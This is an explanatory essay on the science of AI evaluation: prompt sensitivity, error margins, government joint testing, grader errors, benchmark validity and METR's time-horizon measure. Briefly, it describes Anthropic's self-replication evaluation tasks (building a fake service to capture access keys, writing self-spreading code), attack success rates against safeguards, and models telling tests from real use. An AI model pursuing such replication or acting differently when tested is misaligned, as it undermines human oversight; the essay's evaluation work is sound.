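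NIST's tests still cover only part of how people use face recognition software. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a search matched a poor image from a shop camera to his driving licence photograph. Most of the photographs in NIST's tests are much clearer than that image, and the tests don't cover how an officer decides what to do with a match.

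### How prompts changed the scores

NIST could run every face recognition program the same way because each one took photographs and returned a number. Language models take text, and testers found that trivial details of that text could change a model's score.

The swing of up to 76 percentage points that Apollo Research cited comes from a 2023 paper by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. They varied only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a question and its answer. The 76-point swing occurred on one task with one mid-sized open model, Llama 2 13B. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was about 7.5 points, closer to the roughly 5 points that Anthropic reported. Using larger models, more worked examples in the prompt or models trained to follow instructions did not remove the problem. A format that suited one model often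 didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt did not make the comparison fair.

Results also depended on the scoring method. In June 2023 the AI company Hugging Face investigated why its leaderboard gave Meta's largest LLaMA model a much lower MMLU score than Meta had published. Three widely used programs tested the model on the same questions. Two gave about 64%, and the third gave 49%. One of the first two checked which of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, while the third compared the probabilities of the full answers. All three results were called MMLU scores, much as different dummies had all met the specification that the court rejected in 1972.

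Later studies confirmed that the way a benchmark is run could change rankings. In one study, changing the order of MMLU's answer options, or the method of choosing the model's answer, moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions could change both the models' scores and their ranking. They recommended testing models with many wordings.

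Newer work suggests that part of the fragility came from the scoring methods. In 2025 Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct in meaning, the scores varied much less and the rankings became more consistent. Rigid scoring had marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. The 76-point swing is therefore a poor guide to newer models under better scoring, but it is still good evidence that a benchmark's name alone doesn't specify how a model was tested, and that testers need to publish their prompts and scoring rules too.

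### Safety policies and government institutes

In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which tied security and release decisions to test results. A model that reached a level called ASL-3 needed stronger protection against theft, and the company could not release it if expert testers showed that it posed a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to test for this level whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months.

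One ability the policy covered was surviving and spreading without human help. The evaluation had five tasks, designed with advice from a third-party evaluator now called METR and meant to be easier than surviving and spreading in practice. In one, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service and capture its users' access keys. In another, it had to write a program that used a language model to spread between computers. The threshold was success on half of the tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, the model passed only a simplified version of one task, so the stricter rules did not apply.

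The threshold was clear enough for outsiders to see what result would trigger action, but as a measurement it was much less developed than NIST's face recognition tests. There were only five tasks, so each was worth 20 percentage points, and nobody had shown that success on them predicted what a model could do on its own in the real world. Making the tasks easier than the dangerous activities themselves was a sensible precaution, because the company would act too early rather than too late. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the threshold into a checkpoint that would lead to more testing but not automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

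OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, with the American one inside NIST. At Seoul, several governments agreed to form a network of these institutes. The EU also passed its AI Act in 2024. Benchmark scores were appearing in procurement guidelines and policy debates in the same period, as *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* notes.

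In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the institutes' tools included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. General science tests were becoming too easy just as fast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 56% to 87.7% with OpenAI's o3, while experts with PhDs scored 69.7%.

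The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, warned that an "evaluation gap" for safety persisted. It called methods for assessing risk immature and said a model could pass current tests and still be unsafe. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy quoted this warning when it invited researchers to apply for grants to build better tests. It wanted tests hard enough that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could do serious harm. Many existing tests measured only simpler skills that such harm would require. Cybench, for instance, didn't directly test whether a model could find the unknown software flaws that elite hackers exploit.

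## Repeatability of AI test results: statistics, protocols and joint testing, 2024 to 2026

Companies and governments that act on AI test scores need to know how much a score can vary by chance and how much it depends on who ran the test. Since 2024, researchers and government institutes have tried to measure both.

### Where the differences come from

Rerunning an AI benchmark reveals only some of the errors that could affect its score, whereas a steel laboratory can check its repeatability by breaking more bars from the same batch.

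| Source of variation | Example | Does a rerun by the same team reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Other questions on the same subject would have been harder | No |
| Randomness in outputs | The model answers the same question differently each time | Yes |
| Prompts and settings | The team's settings cut off long answers before the model finishes | No |
| Tools and test environment | A virtual computer crashes during a hacking task | Sometimes |
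| Grader | A language model marks a wrong answer as right | Only if the grader is inconsistent |
| Model version | A cloud provider runs a compressed copy of the model | Only if the provider changes something between runs |
| Answer key | The expert who wrote the question made a mistake | No |

Tests of AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools and act in several steps, often need a simulated person. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of a customer service benchmark in which a second language model played the customer. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

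### Error margins and the rule of three

The simplest error margin covers only the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, so the plausible range is 76.5% to 83.5%. If a policy requires action at 85%, the model appears safely below the threshold.

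But many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage or problem, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Suppose the 500 questions come in groups of five, and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Because each answer is correlated with four others, the variance of the average is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if the answers were independent. The estimate is then only as precise as one from about 167 independent questions. The margin grows by a factor of √3 to 6.1 points, and the range becomes 73.9% to 86.1%, which no longer excludes 85%.

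When test problems are linked, one early error can noticeably change the score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. An agent using GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without internet access but only 21 with it. Most of this difference came from one set of linked problems, in which the agent with internet access made an early sign error and carried it through the rest.

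The formula for the margin doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because *p* is then 0 and so is the margin. Testers can instead use the condition for Apollo Research's statistical guarantee, (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the condition holds when *p* is at least about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 100 independent trials can claim only that the failure rate is below 3%. A claim of "under 1 in 10,000" therefore needs 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then need about 47,000 trials.

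A tester might reach 30,000 trials by running 300 prompts 100 times each. But if the model responds to any given prompt the same way every time, only 300 of those trials are independent, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, not 0.01%.

Keller, Steed and Bergman point out in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that some published results don't include even the simple margin of error. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that began as the American AI safety institute.

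### NIST's guidance on statistics and practice

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two things a benchmark score can measure, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

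The two need different margins. Suppose the model in the earlier example answers 500 independent questions, and three-quarters of the variance in its answers comes from differences in question difficulty and one-quarter from the model's inconsistency on the same question. Only the inconsistency affects the margin for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed.

| 95% margin on a score of 80% | Each question asked once | Each question asked ten times |
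|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±1.8 points | ±0.6 points |
| Generalised accuracy | ±3.5 points | ±3.1 points |

Asking the same questions again therefore does little to improve an estimate of generalised accuracy, much as breaking more bars did little to bring two steel laboratories into agreement. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The higher-scoring model in such a pair did better on that set of science questions, but claiming that it is better at science would go beyond the evidence.

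NIST also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have used for a long time. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The method is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability as a fixed number but treats question difficulties as random draws from a distribution. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from a plain average, but with narrower margins of error.

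It also revealed patterns that the averages had hidden. A set of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A model tended to get a given table question either always right or always wrong, but it was more likely to change its answer between tries on the arguments. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties had little relation to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

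The narrower margins depend on stronger assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but they can't easily check that the questions are a random sample from a larger population. Experts usually write benchmark questions one at a time and keep the ones they like, so the population that generalised accuracy refers to may be vague.

NIST's other document, AI 800-2, covers the whole process of running an automated benchmark. NIST opened the draft to public comment in January 2026, and in July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* still linked to that version. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST asks evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how people will use the result, to report confidence intervals, and to avoid claims that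 go beyond the test. NIST also warns that a model with internet access can look up the answers.

AI 800-2 is voluntary and much less specific than ASTM's standard for impact tests. Two teams could follow its advice and still run the same benchmark with different prompts.

### Three joint tests by governments

The network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed at Seoul to form began work in November 2024. Its joint tests are the closest AI has come to interlaboratory studies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint tests.

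The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it then called itself, described the first joint test as a pilot. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. They chose easy, well-known benchmarks to study the testing process rather than the model.

| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 score |
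|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first results were 6.5 points apart. The institutes exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model could write.

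The formula used for steel laboratories, applied to the first set of GSM8K results, implies that two institutes could ordinarily differ by about 9.5 points. For the corrected results, the figure is about 2.4 points. Both figures are very rough because they come from only three institutes, and 2.4 is probably too low because the institutes had seen each other's results before they agreed. A fourth institute working alone would introduce its own bugs. Toxicologists avoid this problem by giving laboratories coded chemicals and a fixed procedure. The institutes discussed registering their experiments in advance as a similar remedy.

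The differences in prompting on SQuAD2.0 were deliberate. This benchmark includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether a model will make something up. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The American team's F1 score, which combines the text-retrieval measures precision and recall, was 9.4 points higher than the British team's.

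The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team had written its worked examples in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate analyses for languages from Cantonese to Telugu.

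The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. With roughly 160 tasks per language, a pass rate near 40% had a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points for each model and language, so most comparisons between languages were inconclusive.

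The cybersecurity part came closer to an interlaboratory study. Teams from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on the same two sets of hacking challenges. They started from common settings, with ten tries per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per try. Each team then varied a different setting, so the exercise showed more about the effect of the settings than about differences between the teams.

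One of these settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warned that a stronger model might make better use of the extra tokens. The teams also found that the models had run into bugs in the virtual computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but some of the failures may have been due to the test rather than the model.

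Institutes that take part in a joint test can't necessarily repeat it. Adan and colleagues reviewed each institute's role in the three exercises and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and helped analyse the hacking results, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute that doesn't run the models can find faults in the questions and the grading, but it can't independently check the scores.

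### One correct answer or several in a row

The institutes gave an agent ten tries at each hacking task because a single success or failure can be luck. How to combine the tries depends on the purpose of the test. If a model succeeds half the time and its errors are unrelated, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and a 6% chance of succeeding every time. A criminal who wants working malicious code may need only one success, while a hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs every answer to be right.

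In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models from leading companies. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text ones.

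Much of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. A fall to about 86% is therefore unsurprising given the single-try scores, but a buyer who has seen only "97%" may not think to do the calculation.

The prompts also overrepresent easy tasks that models fail. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five current models had failed it at least once in four tries, because prompts that every model always answers correctly can't distinguish between the models. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a model fails on ordinary easy tasks, where the rate is probably lower.

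### Unreliable graders and wrong answer keys

Adding more questions reduces random error, but not the error from a grader that is too lenient. In the institutes' third exercise, two language models graded the agents' behaviour and people then checked it. One model disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the people.

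The effect of a grader's mistakes on a score depends on their direction. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 40% of cases, and the grader passes 30% of the unsafe cases and fails 12% of the safe ones. Its grades differ from human judgements in about 23% of cases, and it gives a pass rate of 53%. If people grade a random sample of the same cases, the tester can estimate both error rates and use them to correct the pass rate to 40%. The network's July guidance recommends checking every automated grader against human judgements in this way.

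Simple agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of problem, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

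Grading by a fixed rule is consistent but can still be wrong. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues wanted to grade answers without a language model. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, so it is hard to compare answers with a program. The researchers therefore added specific values to each problem, such as a particle's mass and speed, so that the answer was a number that was hard to guess.

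Even so, the researchers at first marked some correct answers wrong. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have failed several problems, but consulting the physicists who had supplied those problems revealed subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. The agent's answers agreed with every corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Analysis after the tests also showed that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted the alternatives the agents had chosen.

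Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but not lower it. PCAST had a similar concern about fingerprint researchers who removed apparent clerical errors after seeing the results. The physics corrections are more convincing, because an agent is very unlikely to reach the right number by chance. But Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

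Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score 96%, and a model that scores 98% must have matched some of the wrong answers. At that level, the benchmark no longer shows which model is better.

### The same prompt or the best prompt

As the SQuAD2.0 results illustrate, evaluators of language models have to choose whether to standardize the prompt. If every team uses the same basic prompt, their results will agree more closely, but they may all underestimate the model. If each team looks for the best prompt, the score will depend partly on the team's skill at prompting.

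In its July guidance, the network recommends always scoring every model's answers in the same way. It recommends keeping the prompts and settings the same across models when testing how well a particular prompt works, but adapting them to each model when testing what the model can do.

When evaluators try many prompts, the one that scores best may have done so partly by luck on those questions. Baidu's repeated submissions to ImageNet gave it an unfair advantage in much the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells evaluators in its guidance to divide the benchmark into three separate sets, with two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80% of the questions for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score.

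This removes the bias but widens the margin of error. Of 500 independent questions, 100 to 150 remain for the final score, so the margin on a score of 80% grows from 3.5 points to between 6 and 8. The network says these percentages are only a starting point and the number of questions matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark may have to choose between finding a good prompt and measuring its effect precisely.

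The right choice depends on what decision the result will inform. A company choosing between two models needs a fair comparison, and a fixed procedure or equal effort on each model is usually enough. A government that wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack should give most weight to the highest well-supported score. If one team gets a model to do something dangerous, another team's failure with a worse prompt doesn't disprove the finding, and the second team should try to repeat the successful method.

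Repeating a test requires knowing the method, which evaluators may hesitate to publish if it draws out a dangerous ability. The institutes discussed this at a meeting in San Diego in 2025. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable. They did not settle how much information evaluators should share, how strict a template for test reports should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

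The July guidance also asks evaluators to record details that they might not expect to matter, such as the provider and the model version, as well as the prompts, and to keep complete logs of the questions, the answers and the grader's decisions. Providers may run the same model with different limits on text length, or store its numbers less precisely to save memory. Outputs can also vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

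Within automated testing, the guidance covers only existing benchmarks, mainly tests of what a model can do. It does not cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, tests that need experts to judge professional work, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. For agents, it says many of the same practices apply but refers readers elsewhere for the rest. Safety policies depend heavily on the kinds of test the guidance leaves out. For example, Anthropic's five tasks on surviving and spreading without human help were agent tasks that the company created for the purpose.

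### Publishing the answers or hiding the questions

Most benchmark reports give only an average score for each model, although the tester has a result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish these individual results, together with the questions, the models' answers and the test conditions. Its authors have started an archive called OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

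Such data can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 83% on the same 500 questions. From the averages alone, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 4.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the results for each question show that the higher-scoring model got 20 questions right that the other missed, and missed only 5 that the other got right, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.9 points and the difference is statistically significant.

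The same method can also show that a gap is less certain than it looks. With internet access, Astra solved 49 of the physics problems and an agent using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Opus solved none that Astra had missed, so the two disagreed on only three problems. If two equally good agents disagreed on three problems, the same agent would solve all three a quarter of the time.

Other researchers can also use the data to look for faulty questions. If weak models get a question right more often than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong. Researchers can check whether the results fit the claim that a set of questions measures one ability, as psychologists have long done with their own tests.

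The main objection is that published questions can end up in the training data of new models. The proposal describes this problem as manageable. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about 20% of their prompts and keeping the rest private.

In July 2026, NIST started AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that tests models on data NIST doesn't release. Organisations can submit a private dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer their models, according to NIST's road map (NIST, 2026). NIST will publish the scores with their uncertainty. The platform began with three tests and results from one model, but NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests. The first three use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has warned against reading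 too much into the early results because there are so few tests.

As in NIST's face recognition tests, secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also hides mistakes in the answer key from outsiders. The physicists found their errors only because somebody examined the problems that the best agent had "failed". NIST could publish each model's result on each question without revealing the questions. Outsiders could then calculate their own margins and point out suspicious questions, but they would still need NIST and the data's owner to check the answers.

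## Meaning of AI test results: what scores say about behaviour outside the test, 2024 to 2026

Two laboratories can get the same score for a model and both misinterpret it. If a model answers 95% of medical exam questions correctly in every laboratory that tests it, a hospital still doesn't know whether patients who consult the model will get good advice. Since 2024 researchers have looked more closely at what AI benchmarks measure and whether the scores predict behaviour outside the test. They have also found that some models can tell a test from real use, a problem that doesn't arise when testing steel bars.

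### Audits of popular benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of construct validity. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks and found 2,189 candidate papers. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers checked those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed.

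About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested ("harmlessness" is a typical example). That leaves only about 41% with a definition most researchers would accept. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare results.

Only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed include any questions picked at random from a defined set. For the rest, it is hard to say what larger population of questions a score describes. One example is a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the benchmark won't show whether a model struggles with larger numbers.

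Many of these judgements were subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. The audit also counts only what papers report, so a benchmark whose authors gave no evidence of validity may still be a good one, though nobody has checked, as with many psychological questionnaires. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since adapted Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks.

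*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them published in 2023 or later. Eriksson and colleagues work at the European Commission's research centre but wrote in their own names. They describe technical problems, such as poor documentation, and problems caused by commercial pressure to report record scores. One problem is "safetywashing": scores on some safety benchmarks closely track general ability, so a company can appear to have made a model safer when it has only made it more capable. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the safety score lacks discriminant validity. Because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected critical papers, their review shows the range of things that can go wrong but not how often they do.

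In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether well-known benchmarks cover the risks that European regulators care about. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 abilities and 9 tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. The researchers sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, into these 22 categories. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the model that agreed most closely, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection.

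It placed more than 100,000 questions under hallucination (stating false things as fact), mostly because it counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

These zeros are believable, since nobody would expect an exam in law or biology to test self-replication. But comparing the AI judge's labels with experts' gives them little support. The whole collection has only 17 weapons questions, so a sample of 597 had about a 5% chance of including one and couldn't show whether the judge recognises questions in such rare categories. The larger counts mean less than they seem to. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but Prandi and colleagues counted 115,700, which is exactly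 the total when its 99,842 practice questions for training models are included.

The study also doesn't show that nobody tests for these abilities, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and the confidential tests that companies commission from outside evaluators. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities a model would need to copy itself, which the institute had released by spring 2025. The study does support the narrower finding that a company can't cover the code's list of risks by reporting scores on well-known benchmarks.

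### From a concept to a number

Hanna Wallach and colleagues proposed a more careful way to build a test in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They adapted a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measuring ideas such as democracy. Evaluators first turn a broad idea into an explicit definition, then operationalise it by building a procedure that produces numbers. They apply the procedure, check whether the numbers measure what they are said to measure, and revise the definition or the procedure if they don't.

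The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a model to break its rules. It is meant to show how easily people can get the model to help with something harmful. A precise definition has to specify who the attackers are, which kinds of help count as harmful, and how many attempts each attacker gets. For example, a teenager who gives up after one refusal and a criminal who runs automated attempts all night are different threats, and a company could reasonably want to measure either.

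To apply the definition, evaluators choose harmful requests, attack methods and a judge that decides whether each answer counts as a success. Small choices here can greatly change the success rate. Suppose an attack works on any request 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent. The success rate is 5% with one attempt per request, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the attack instead always works on 5% of the requests and never on the others, the rate stays at 5% however often the attacker tries. A company that reports "5%" from single attempts could be describing either model.

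Next, the evaluators check whether the attack success rate measures the strength of a model's safeguards. In 2024 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that existing judges had counted many vague or useless answers as harmful, and so had counted the attacks as successful. A low rate can mislead too, because a weak model may lack the ability to help an attacker. If the rate does measure the strength of safeguards, it should rise when the evaluators remove them, and skilled human attackers should succeed more often against models with high rates. Alexandra Chouldechova, Wallach and colleagues argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that published attack success rates often can't be compared, because teams have measured different things under the same name.

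The framework's main benefit is that readers who disagree with the definition can see it without having to reconstruct it from the test questions. The framework doesn't determine which definition to choose.

### Test scores and controlled trials

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), also led by Bean, compares how models score on their own with what people achieve using them. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, such as a web search.

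When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right suggestion from the several the model offered. The researchers also tried replacing the people with a language model that played the patient, but the simulated patients did better than the real people and poorly predicted how those people would do.

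The models were from 2024 and the participants weren't ill, so the exact gap may not apply to patients today. The reason for the gap probably still applies: exam questions contain all the relevant facts, while much of a doctor's skill is getting those facts from the patient.

A biology trial found a similar gap. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, half with language models and half with only the internet. About four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the main sequence of procedures, too few for the trial to rule out a useful benefit. The novices with language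 models did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, and a combined estimate put their advantage at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

In early 2025, the best AI models could fix more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. The evaluator METR ran a trial in the same period in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

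METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that newer tools had reversed the first trial's result. Developers from that trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those omissions make the result harder to interpret, but they also suggest that the tools had become more useful.

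In software, test scores can also be compared with whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. In 2026 METR asked maintainers to review code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, for reasons including poor style and damage to other parts of the program.

The benchmarks can still be useful despite these results. They tested what a model could do alone on a clearly specified problem, and companies or journalists then drew broader conclusions from the scores about doctors, laboratories and programmers.

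### METR's task lengths

METR tried to produce a number with a more obvious meaning. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues described 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on many of them and estimated the rest, then ran 13 models released since 2019 on the same tasks. Models usually succeeded on short tasks and failed on long ones, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

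log-odds of success = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. The "time horizon" *h* is the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time. The formula is close to the statistical model that NIST later recommended for benchmarks, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. An AI model with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 will succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of 4-hour tasks.

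The best model in the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasters and journalists soon began extrapolating this trend. Unlike an exam percentage, the horizon had no maximum, and an hour of work was easy to picture.

A model with a one-hour horizon will fail half of its attempts at tasks that take a person an hour, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time. The human times came from people who were new to the code they worked on. When METR compared them with the regular maintainers on some of its own software, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. If the times came from employees who knew the code, the same model would have a much shorter horizon.

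The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine, since one task can be trivial for a model and another impossible even if both take a person equally long. METR's later work partly supports them. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, but the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. The growth trend therefore seems more general than the horizon in hours, which describes a particular kind of task.

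METR revised the measure in January 2026. It expanded the set to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take people over eight hours, and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A month later, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, and said that few of the tasks were still too hard for the model. Longer tasks take a lot of work to build, because somebody has to spend days doing each one to time it.

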